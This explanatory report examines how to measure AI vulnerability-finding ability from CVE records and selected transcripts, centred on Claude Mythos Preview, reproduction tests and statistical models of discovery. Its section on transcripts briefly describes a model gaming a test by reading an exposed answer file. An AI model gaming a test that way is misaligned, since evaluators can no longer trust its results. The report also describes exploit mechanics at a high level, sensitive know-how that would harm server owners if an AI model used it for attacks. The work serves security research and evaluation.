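# Measuring AI Cyber Capability from Vulnerability Records and Code Changes

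## How software vulnerabilities are found, recorded and fixed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what it should not allow, such as reading another user's files or taking over the machine. For decades people found these flaws by hand, with some help from automated tools, and the work was slow and expensive. AI models now do a good deal of this work. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding and using flaws that it gave access only to selected organisations. People soon began arguing about how good the model really was.

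AI developers publish findings they consider impressive and a few transcripts, which are logs of a model's reasoning, commands and results during a task. Outsiders can also examine public records that the developer didn't select, including entries in the international list of disclosed vulnerabilities, security fixes in open-source software, and code changes in general. Code churn measures those changes as the number of lines that programmers or models add, change or delete in a period, often divided by the size of the code base. Counts from these records may be more reliable evidence of what a model can do than examples chosen by its developer. Many flaws never enter the public record, so it helps to know how flaws get recorded before judging whether the counts are reliable.

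### From discovery to patch

A software library that opens image files might copy each picture's title into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the title's length. A title that is too long would run past the end of the block and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. Programmers call this a buffer overflow.

The person who finds a vulnerability may work for the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) or may be an outsider hoping for a bug bounty, a payment that many vendors offer for each valid report. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024.

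The finder then has to check the suspected flaw, because a suspicious line of code may turn out to be harmless. An earlier part of the program might already refuse long titles, for example. A buffer overflow is easy to check, since the finder can feed the library a crafted image and see whether it crashes or triggers an automatic memory checker. A missing permission check or weak cryptography is harder to confirm, because no automatic test can do it and someone has to understand how the software should behave. According to Mosk, most documented discoveries by AI systems are memory flaws, which a model can both propose and verify with very little effort. A count of AI discoveries will therefore over-represent flaws that are easy to confirm.

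The finder then reports the flaw to the vendor, either directly or through a bounty programme or a coordinating body. By custom, the finder keeps the details private for a set time, often 90 days, while the vendor works on a fix. This arrangement is called coordinated disclosure, and the private period is called the embargo. Once the vendor accepts the report, the organisation responsible for numbering the flaw reserves an identifier for it, such as CVE-2004-2761. Engineers write and ship the fix, and the public record and a security advisory usually appear at the same time.

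Users still have to install the update. Mosk could observe when vendors issued fixes, but not whether or when users installed them. A computer can remain vulnerable to the image-title bug for years after the public record lists a fixed version.

### Issuers, records and severity scores

The identifiers belong to the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. It dates from 1999, and the MITRE corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship, according to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MITRE shares the work of assigning identifiers with other issuers, officially called CVE Numbering Authorities. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported 510 of them, from 42 countries, in May 2026. Many are vendors that issue identifiers for flaws in their own products. Others are open-source foundations,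 research firms or national response teams.

Vendors have considerable influence over how many CVE records their products receive, but they cannot veto a record. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the issuer with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE identifier. If the flaw is already public and that issuer declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another issuer to assign the identifier. If the vendor is not an issuer, MITRE, as issuer of last resort, will accept a request from the finder when the vendor refuses to make one or cannot be reached.

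A CVE record must name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect. It must also describe the flaw, give its type or cause if the issuer can determine one, and link to at least one public reference other than the record itself. It includes the dates when the issuer reserved the identifier and published the record. Most recent records also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects factors such as how complex an attack would be and what privileges the attacker would need. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 and above count as Critical.

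The first severity score comes from the record's issuer, so a vendor is often rating its own flaw. Scoring has also become more complete. In *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a public dataset of CVE records from the research group Epoch AI, 942 of the 1,986 records from January 2022 lack a usable score, compared with 572 of the 12,087 from November 2026. This change alone would have increased the number of records rated High or Critical between those dates.

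Credit for the finder is even less complete. The CVE Program forbids issuers to name the finder in a record's description and makes the separate credit field optional. Mosk found that the official record names a finder for fewer than half of all CVEs, and reached 73% only by also searching vendors' advisories, bounty programmes and open-source databases. Anyone counting the flaws that an AI system found starts from this incomplete field.

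Researchers often work from a second source, the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. The database takes in each CVE record, typically within an hour, and NIST staff then enrich it by adding a standard weakness type, a machine-readable list of affected products, and a severity score where one is missing. NIST used to aim to enrich every record, but submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and a backlog built up. On 15 April 2026, NIST therefore began prioritizing flaws that attackers already use, software used within the federal government, and certain critical software (NIST, 2026). It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the issuer has supplied one. A study that takes severity or weakness type from this database has a break in its source about a week after Mythos Preview was announced.

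### How a flaw can stay out of the count

Many flaws have no record because nobody reported them. An attacker who finds the image-title bug has good reason to keep it secret. Other flaws are still under embargo, and most of those will appear in the records later.

Silent fixes are harder to account for. The CVE Program tells issuers not to number a flaw they do not intend to disclose, unless it is already public or someone else will make it public. It recommends, but does not require, disclosure where the flaw could cause significant harm or where people other than the vendor need to act. If the library's own developers scan their code with an AI model, find the missing length check, correct it in the next routine update and tell nobody, they have probably broken no mandatory rule. The only trace is a changed line of code, which the public cannot see if the code is closed. The rules also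 advise against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as software a bank writes only for its own use.

The rules count two flaws as separate vulnerabilities if they are independently fixable, meaning a programmer could repair one without repairing the other. A flaw in an image library used by fifty products gets one identifier, whereas the same mistake made by fifty vendors in their own code should get fifty. An issuer who can't tell whether two problems are independently fixable should assign a single identifier. A model that reports twenty crashes with one underlying cause should therefore be credited with one record, and a fair count of its work depends partly on how an issuer reads the code.

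Issuers also turn reports down, usually because the behaviour has no effect on security or because somebody else reported it first. *All American CVE Rejects*, by the security firm runZero, counts 1,648 rejected identifiers with a 2025 label, compared with about 40,000 records created with that label. Issuers dropped 1,545 of the 1,648 before publication. The count excludes reports that a vendor dismissed before anyone reserved an identifier, and no central list of those exists.

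Some practices raise the count even when nobody has become better at finding flaws. Under the same rules, an issuer who still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning an identifier. The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, became an issuer in February 2024 and then assigned identifiers to thousands of bug fixes that they had carried back into older versions. Epoch AI gives this as a reason for the high number of reports in 2024 and 2025.

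### Publication dates and discovery dates

A CVE record has no reliable field for the date someone found the flaw. The closest substitute is the reservation date. Mosk treats the gap between reservation and publication as a lower bound on the time from discovery to disclosure, since the finder must have known of the flaw before the issuer reserved a number. Publication dates also cluster for reasons unrelated to discovery. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on a monthly "Patch Tuesday", and Oracle issues its critical updates once a quarter, so flaws that a model found over ten weeks can all be published on the same day.

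The year in the identifier is no better a guide, because it may be the year of reservation, first disclosure or publication. Sometimes an identifier appears in public, for instance in a vendor's advisory, before its record exists. MITRE calls these cases "Reserved But Public" and invites readers to report them in *Contacting the CVE Program*. Publication timestamps can also be wrong. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027. Such errors hardly matter for yearly totals, but they could matter when comparing the weeks just before and just after a model's launch.

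### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and attacking someone

People often use "cyber capability" for three different abilities: finding a flaw, building an exploit and carrying out an attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the first two. Finding the flaw means noticing that the library never checks the length of the title. Building an exploit means producing an input that uses the flaw, here an image whose title overwrites memory so precisely that the computer runs instructions chosen by the exploit writer. That usually takes far more skill than causing a crash. An attack uses the exploit against a real target, which involves getting the image to a victim, avoiding detection and then reaching something worth stealing or breaking.

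To create a CVE record, an issuer needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, but not a working exploit. A count of CVE records is therefore evidence about discovery, but provides little direct evidence about exploits or attacks. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits do support each other, though. A working exploit is about the best proof that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its skill at writing exploits. Fewer false alarms means higher precision (the share of reported findings that are real vulnerabilities) and less work for the people who check each report.

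### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* describes it as a general-purpose model that is strong in security because of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. Given a short instruction and access to a program, it reads the code, looks for ways the program might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

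Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access for defensive work on their own and open-source software. Anthropic counted itself among the twelve launch partners. The others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA; the network-equipment company Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised participants credits worth as much as $100 million for using the model, and pledged another $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software. At the programme's price of $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of a word), $100 million would pay for 800 billion tokens.

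On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners have so far found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching them. Most of those flaws had no public record when Anthropic first reported the figure in May. The starting point is also unclear, because many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the April announcement.

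Counts of new vulnerability records rose steeply that spring, and people disagree about why. Epoch AI raises the possibility that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much money looking. Mythos Preview was also not the only new model in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and started a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May. A flaw that a large vendor disclosed in June might therefore have been found by Mythos Preview, by an OpenAI model, or by an engineer who used neither.

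## Selected transcripts and example findings

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, vendors had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Nearly all the others were still secret, so outsiders had to judge the model mainly from a few findings that Anthropic's researchers chose to describe. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the day of the announcement, presents these findings mostly as written accounts rather than raw transcripts.

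### What Anthropic showed in April 2026

The researchers put each program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet access. They then ran Mythos Preview through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a paragraph-long prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Each run ended with either a report or a statement that the model had found nothing. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers assigned each run a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another run of the model then checked whether each report was "real and interesting".

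Their most detailed example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The flaw is in the code that shares files over a network, which copies login data from an incoming message into a 128-byte block of memory. A header takes up the first 32 bytes, leaving room for 96, but the code accepts up to 400. An attacker can therefore write up to 304 bytes past the end of the block, the same kind of mistake as the unchecked image title. Two common defences did not apply. The compiler added a guard value only to functions containing character arrays, and this block was an array of integers. FreeBSD also loads its core code at a predictable address. The exploit needed over 1,000 bytes of attack data but could fit only 200 in each message, so Mythos Preview spread the data over six messages. An attacker with no account could use the exploit to take full control of the server.

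The other much-discussed example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When a computer sends data over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checks that the end of each reported range is plausible but doesn't check the start. To check whether position *a* comes before *b*, OpenBSD tests whether *a* − *b*, stored as a signed 32-bit number, is negative. This works only if the positions are less than 2³¹ apart. An attacker can choose a start about 2³¹ away that OpenBSD treats as both before the gap and after the last byte received. OpenBSD then deletes the only gap in the list, tries to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crashes.

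Readers need the number of attempts to calculate a success rate from successes like these. Carlini and colleagues reported that number for only some results.

| Result | Attempts disclosed | Cost disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw, plus several dozen other findings | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 |
| Several flaws in FFmpeg, a video library | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 |
| FreeBSD flaw and exploit | None | None |
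| Exploits for known Linux flaws, more than half of attempts successful | 40 flaws, which the model picked from a list of 100 | Under $2,000 for one published exploit |
| 181 working exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine | "Several hundred" for the older model Opus 4.6, none stated for Mythos Preview | None |
| Complete control of ten open-source programs | About 7,000 runs | None |

The OpenBSD runs cost less than $20 each on average. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. For FreeBSD, they said only that the model had scanned hundreds of files over several hours.

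Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table comes from giving each model one attempt at each of the same 7,000 or so entry points, so selective examples can't explain the difference between the models. Mythos Preview gained complete control in about one attempt in 700, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never did.

### The argument from selection

Ten days after the announcement, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the main objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They wrote that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" and could not judge whether those successes were representative.

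If a model succeeds in 1% of runs and its developer runs it 1,000 times, the developer can expect about ten successes and could publish their transcripts without saying anything false. A model that succeeds in half of its runs would produce ten successes in about twenty runs. Someone who saw only the transcripts might not be able to tell the two models apart. Even a model that succeeds in 0.1% of runs has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent runs.

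The FreeBSD exploit works, so Mythos Preview can build such an exploit at least sometimes, however many runs failed. Even a low success rate may be worrying if an attacker can afford the failed runs. At $20 a run and a 1% success rate, each success would cost $2,000 on average, which is cheap for control of a valuable server. But the example doesn't show how often the model would succeed on other software, or how much better it is than a model whose developer ran it fewer times.

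Selection may also have made the model look weaker than it was. Anthropic could give only vague accounts of flaws that vendors had not yet patched, and Carlini and colleagues said the exploits they could discuss were the simplest ones. They also reported some failures. For example, after several thousand scans of Linux, the model had not exploited any of the remotely triggerable flaws it found. So a reader could not estimate the size of the selection bias or be sure of its direction.

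Schneier and Lie pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often Mythos Preview had flagged harmless code. Anthropic had said that expert contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That figure doesn't give the error rate of the model's unfiltered output. In the 1% example, ten real flaws might come with no false reports, or with 200. With 200, precision would be under 5%, and someone would have to work through 210 reports to find the ten.

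This complaint is weaker for memory flaws, since an automatic checker can confirm them. Carlini and colleagues said they had not yet found any false positives in FFmpeg, and that Mozilla had confirmed all 112 Firefox flaws they had earlier reported using Opus 4.6. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, also found "barely any false positives" in a Mythos Preview scan (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). The complaint is stronger for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a login page that a stranger can bypass, for which Carlini and colleagues acknowledged they had no near-perfect check.

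Readers also can't easily tell from a polished example how much people helped. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview found almost all the flaws without human intervention after the first prompt. People still chose the software and built the harness, and in some browser cases the researchers worked with the model to make its first exploit more severe.

The Firefox figure is easy to misunderstand. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, had found the flaws behind the 181 exploits, and that the test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's other defences. Carlini and colleagues had disclosed both facts, mentioning the missing defences in a footnote. Yet Schneier and Lie described the result as 181 "usable attacks" built from flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The figure is evidence of Mythos Preview's skill at building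 exploits under easier conditions, but it does not measure the model's ability to find flaws in Firefox.

Finally, outsiders could not check most of the claims. For several unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can later use to confirm that the full document has not been changed. Readers cannot judge the document's quality from the hash, and Carlini and colleagues noted that the file could even be empty. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to its vendor, but many people had to form a view of the model well before then. In May, Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* suggested that hinting at capabilities without proving them was a good way to raise the company's valuation. Schneier nonetheless accepted that Mythos Preview and other current models were very good at finding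 flaws.

### What critics wanted instead

Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. A reader commenting under their essay as "K.S." relied on CVE counts instead, writing, "I don't see a flood of critical CVEs getting patched", and concluded that there was no evidence for the claims about Mythos Preview. The comment appeared ten days after the announcement. Embargoes often last 90 days, so a flood of records would hardly have been visible by then even if every claim were true.

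In *The Mythos Hype Index*, Kjoelen (2026), chief information security officer at the security firm Barracuda, made a more careful attempt, comparing the predicted surge in AI discoveries with the growth in CVE records and the number that credited AI. The surge had not yet appeared in mid-May. Kjoelen treated public records as a check on developers' claims but considered raw CVE volume a poor guide to an organisation's own risk.

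In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the AI security company AISLE, wrote that the metric that matters is whether a project's maintainers accept the reports and fixes. He cited more than 180 externally validated CVEs as part of AISLE's record. None of these writers proposed code churn as the measure.

### Could other models find the same flaws?

Fort also tested how unusual Anthropic's examples were. He extracted the function containing the FreeBSD flaw, told eight models that it handled network data, and asked them to assess its security. Most were small, cheap models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered a single question and could not run code. All eight recognised the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time.

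Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, fully recovered the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2 partially recovered it, and Qwen3 32B described the code as robust. The models had help here as well, because the prompt included an instruction to consider how the sequence numbers wrap around, the property that makes the flaw possible. Fort described the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

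The perfect FreeBSD score is also less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every piece of code vulnerable would have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this problem, Fort gave most of the same models both the original function and the patched one. The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the original, but in 13 of 19 runs on the patched version they reported a flaw that was no longer there. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to get every run right.

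AISLE sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, so it had a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the system around a model matters more than the model. *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, a later AISLE marketing article, states that most of the eight models "recovered the same analysis", which is generous given the OpenBSD result. In October 2026 AISLE announced that it was joining Cohere, which develops its own AI models. However, Fort published the full prompts and transcripts, so critics could see the hints.

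*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning tools, removed most of the help. It gave five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per flaw, and none of the 40 runs on either flaw gave a completely correct answer. On OpenBSD, Qwen came closest, mentioning the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding only once. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 partly identified the flaw twice. Opus 4.6 named the right function seven times, but only after reporting a different bug.

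The models did much better when the researchers showed them just the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then partly identified the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs. No run received a full mark, which also required explaining the overflow in terms of the 400-byte limit. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 found all three parts of the flaw once and two parts in the other seven runs. Gemini missed it every time. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in picking the right function out of a long file, the step that Fort's first test skipped.

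All eight of Semgrep's runs failed, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as about 31%. Anthropic, by comparison, had made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD. Those runs were spread over many files, and Anthropic did not say how many covered the flawed file, so nobody outside the company could match the search effort exactly.

The harness also made a large difference. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each reproduced the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, using a workflow that split the code into chunks. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, although it had missed that flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 failed to reproduce the OpenBSD flaw in any of its three runs. Neither model fully reproduced Anthropic's FFmpeg example.

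Fort then answered part of the criticism in *System Over Model*. He built a simple scanner that writes a short briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and reviews its own findings several times. He gave six models the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. In 17 of 18 runs on the patched version, they correctly did not report it. The review stage seems to have removed most of the false alarms from the earlier test.

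Fort also ran the scanner over roughly 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD, which produced hundreds of candidate flaws. After closer review of the 30 or 40 ranked highest, he reported several bugs to the maintainers, who confirmed some of them. This work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100 in model usage. Fort did not claim to have found Anthropic's OpenBSD flaw again. His follow-up also has a small selection problem. Of the flaws AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, an encryption library, he chose to test the scanner on the one that the models detected most reliably, and he acknowledged that they missed some of the others entirely.

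These tests make the FreeBSD flaw weak evidence that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, since much cheaper models can detect it with a suitable harness. The OpenBSD flaw is better for telling models apart. But all of these researchers already knew where the flaw was, which made it much easier to design a successful search. Semgrep's *Mythos* compares these tests to how many vendors rushed to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, after it became public.

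None of the tests challenges Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits, which may be its biggest advance according to both Semgrep and Epoch AI. Fort asked his models to describe an exploit but not to build and run one, and none of them came up with Mythos Preview's approach of splitting the attack over several messages. In May, Anthropic's researchers tested exploit building more directly in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Semgrep later measured how many known flaws a model misses and how many of its reports are wrong, in *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*.

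### What a full set of transcripts can reveal

The argument from selection applies to transcripts that someone has picked out. An organisation that runs its own tests can keep the log of every attempt, including the failures. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs its own tests. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it gave the model hacking puzzles and multi-step simulated attacks. The institute and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, read transcripts systematically to learn how a model reached its results.

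Reading the transcripts can change a success rate considerably. Suppose the model in the earlier example succeeds ten times in 1,000 runs. An evaluator might find that it copied a published solution in three of the successful runs, and that an engineer pointed it to the right file in two others. Its unaided success rate would then be 0.5%. Failed runs can also change the rate. If 200 runs stopped because a tool crashed, the model had only 800 fair attempts, so the original rate was too low.

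Evaluators also look for cheating. For example, a model told to break into a test server might instead find the answer in a file the test's designers left exposed. An automatic scorer would record a success, but someone who read the transcript would see that the model never broke in.

When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to exploit walkthroughs already published online. This is one reason they put more weight on flaws that nobody had found before. Semgrep's automatic scoring gave DeepSeek R1 full marks for one OpenBSD answer because it mentioned all three parts of the flaw, even though the answer concluded that the code was safe.

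Full sets of transcripts also have drawbacks. Reading thousands of them takes a long time, and an AI model used to read them can make mistakes. Outsiders must trust the evaluator's account unless they can see the logs. But transcripts can preserve information that a public record leaves out, such as how much human help a model needed. Before Anthropic's announcement, an independent research company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, whereas Mythos Preview needed none. The flaw has one CVE record, CVE-2026-4747, and would count as one vulnerability in either case.

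## What a count of discoveries can measure

A single CVE record provides little information about a model, so people who rely on public records count many of them. The total depends partly on the model's ability, but also on how many flaws the software contained, how much searching people paid for, how many reports were correct, and how many of the real flaws were made public.

### A simple model of discovery

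Suppose a program contains *S* flaws and an AI model searches the whole program *n* times. Call each complete search a pass, and let *p* be the chance that one pass finds a given flaw. If the passes are independent, a flaw escapes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected number of different flaws found is therefore

*S* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The expected public count is this number times the share of flaws that finders and vendors disclose. The table shows how many flaws are found, before accounting for disclosure, in a program with 200 flaws.

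| Search | *p* | Passes | Expected new finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.02 | 10 | 37 |
| Stronger model | 0.04 | 10 | 67 |
| Weaker model, twice the effort | 0.02 | 20 | 66 |
| Stronger model, second sweep of the same program | 0.04 | 10 more | 45 |

The weaker model almost catches up when someone pays for twice as many passes. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), so the result depends almost entirely on *p* multiplied by *n*. Doubling the spending therefore raises the count about as much as doubling the model's ability, and a reader who sees only the count can't tell which happened. This is why Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

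The stronger model finds about twice as many flaws per pass, but if each pass also costs twice as much, the two models find almost the same number of flaws for the same money.

Counts can also fall while ability stays the same. The stronger model's second sweep finds only 45 new flaws because 133 are left, and a third sweep would find about 30. To find 67 again in the second sweep, the model would need about 17 passes instead of 10. Effort may therefore increase greatly while the yearly count holds steady.

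Different disclosure rates can hide a real difference in ability. If the stronger model's users disclose half of the 67 flaws they find and the weaker model's users disclose 90% of their 37, both public counts come to about 33.

Precision matters mainly because people have limited time to check reports. The 67 real flaws come with about 7 false reports at a precision of 90%, and with about 200 at 25%. Maintainers who can check only 100 reports would confirm all 67 flaws in the first case and about 25 in the second. Precision can at least be measured, because people can check every result that a system delivers. They don't know which flaws it missed in real software, as Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of what AI systems have achieved in vulnerability research.

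So *S* is normally unknown. One could estimate it from how fast the counts fall. In the example, the second sweep finds about a third fewer flaws than the first, which suggests that the first sweep removed a third of the stock and that the program started with about 200. This estimate is valid only if every flaw is equally hard to find.

### When some flaws are harder to find

Some real flaws are much harder to find than others. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, give each flaw its own probability *p*ᵢ, so the expected number of finds is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ over all the flaws.

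Suppose the 200 flaws fall into four groups of 50, with detection probabilities of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per pass. Ten passes find about 38 flaws, 100 passes find about 87, and 1,000 passes find about 136. Each tenfold increase in effort adds about 49 flaws. Doubling the count of 38 takes about 60 passes, or six times the effort.

The easy flaws are found first, so later counts fall faster than in the equal-*p* example. A second sweep of ten passes finds only about 16 new flaws. Someone estimating the original number of flaws from that drop would get about 66, a third of the true number.

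Böhme and Falk found the same kind of diminishing return in fuzzing, the practice of running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they rescaled the recorded times, so that a crash after an hour on one machine became a crash after half an hour on two. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so it makes larger searches look more effective than they would be. Even so, finding each additional vulnerability in a fixed time took exponentially more machines. Adding machines was much more effective at finding the same flaws sooner. One machine took almost six hours to produce crashes in 166 of the test campaigns, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute.

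When flaws vary in difficulty, it is harder to double the count by spending more. A higher count still doesn't show whether spending or ability increased, because a model that was better by the same factor on every flaw would face the same diminishing returns. Spending and ability have different effects when a new model can find flaws that the old one would never have found, since more passes don't help if *p* is zero. Gemini's *p* may have been zero for the OpenBSD flaw, which it never found in Semgrep's tests. A total can't reveal this kind of difference, so it helps to look at which flaws a model found as well as how many.

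Unlike fuzzers, AI models read code and choose where to look, so *p* combines the chance of reaching the right file with the chance of recognising the flaw there. In July, the security-training company PentesterLab (2026) summarised a case in which an autonomous agent missed a flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and frontier models found it only some of the time. A model running on local hardware found it every time, using 120 million tokens in a harness that went through the code file by file. Almost every model recognised the flaw once it reached the right file. If a model has a 10% chance of opening the right file and a 40% chance of then recognising the flaw, *p* is 0.04. A harness that opens every file raises *p* to 0.4 without any improvement in the model.

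The passes are also not fully independent, because a model that misreads a function once may misread it the same way on later passes. In an August summary of another experiment, PentesterLab reported that coordinated agents and agents confined to assigned parts of the code found surprisingly few of the same flaws. Ten passes split between two methods may therefore find more flaws than ten passes with one method.

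Human discoveries aren't independent either, and Ozment criticised most models of vulnerability discovery for assuming that they are. Someone who notices a new kind of mistake in one place will look for it elsewhere and may report a batch, so a single insight can add many discoveries to the count.

### Does searching use up the flaws?

If people find and fix flaws faster than programmers add them, fewer flaws should remain and each should take longer to find. Researchers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether this happens in practice.

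In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether publishing flaws made software safer. If the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, fixing one hardly reduces an attacker's chance of finding another, while the announcement gives attackers something new to use against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next. Under that assumption, discoveries should decline exponentially if searching used up the supply.

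Rescorla looked for this decline in a US government index of vulnerabilities, the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database. Discoveries showed no statistically significant downward trend over the life of Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When Rescorla grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Even an analysis biased towards finding depletion gave a half-life of about two and a half years, and Rescorla could not rule out zero depletion.

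Ozment and Schechter reached a different answer for OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They searched old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared, whereas Rescorla had relied on the affected versions listed in the index. They then tracked the flaws already present in the May 1998 release. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study and 28 in the second half. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data acceptably, and it estimated that 67.6% of these flaws had been found by the end of the study.

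OpenBSD's developers were unusually concerned with security, so the result may not carry over to other software. The decline was also slow. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline, but a later note to that paper refers readers to the 2006 figures instead. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

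The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for most of the original study, but nobody reported it. A falling count shows at most that the flaws people could find with the methods of the time were running out. A new method may raise *p* for thousands of flaws that had been almost impossible to find, and the count will then rise again even though the old code has not changed.

Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure search effort. The drop from 58 reports to 28 might mean that the flaws were running out, or that half as many people were looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they would need to adjust for the searchers' time and skill, which vulnerability reports do not include. Rescorla's only available measure of effort was the number of vulnerabilities found, which was also the quantity under study.

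Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, came closer by counting the people who committed vulnerability fixes. For Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, a web server, the number of people rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More people may have produced more fixes, or more reports may have drawn in more people to fix the flaws. In either case, the number of fixes alone would be a poor guide to how hard the flaws were to find.

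### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The rate at which people rediscover the same flaws offers another way to estimate how many a program contains. Two people searching a program with six flaws will often find the same ones, but they rarely will if it has 6,000, unless some flaws are much easier to find than others.

According to Lbath and colleagues, the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that each year other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the vendor does not yet know about. If that rate stayed constant, someone else would find about 44% of these flaws within ten years.

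If all flaws were equally easy to find, the same percentage would apply to the whole stock, so a program in which outsiders found 57 flaws a year would contain about 1,000. But people who keep flaws secret probably prefer ones that others are unlikely to find, which would make this estimate too high.

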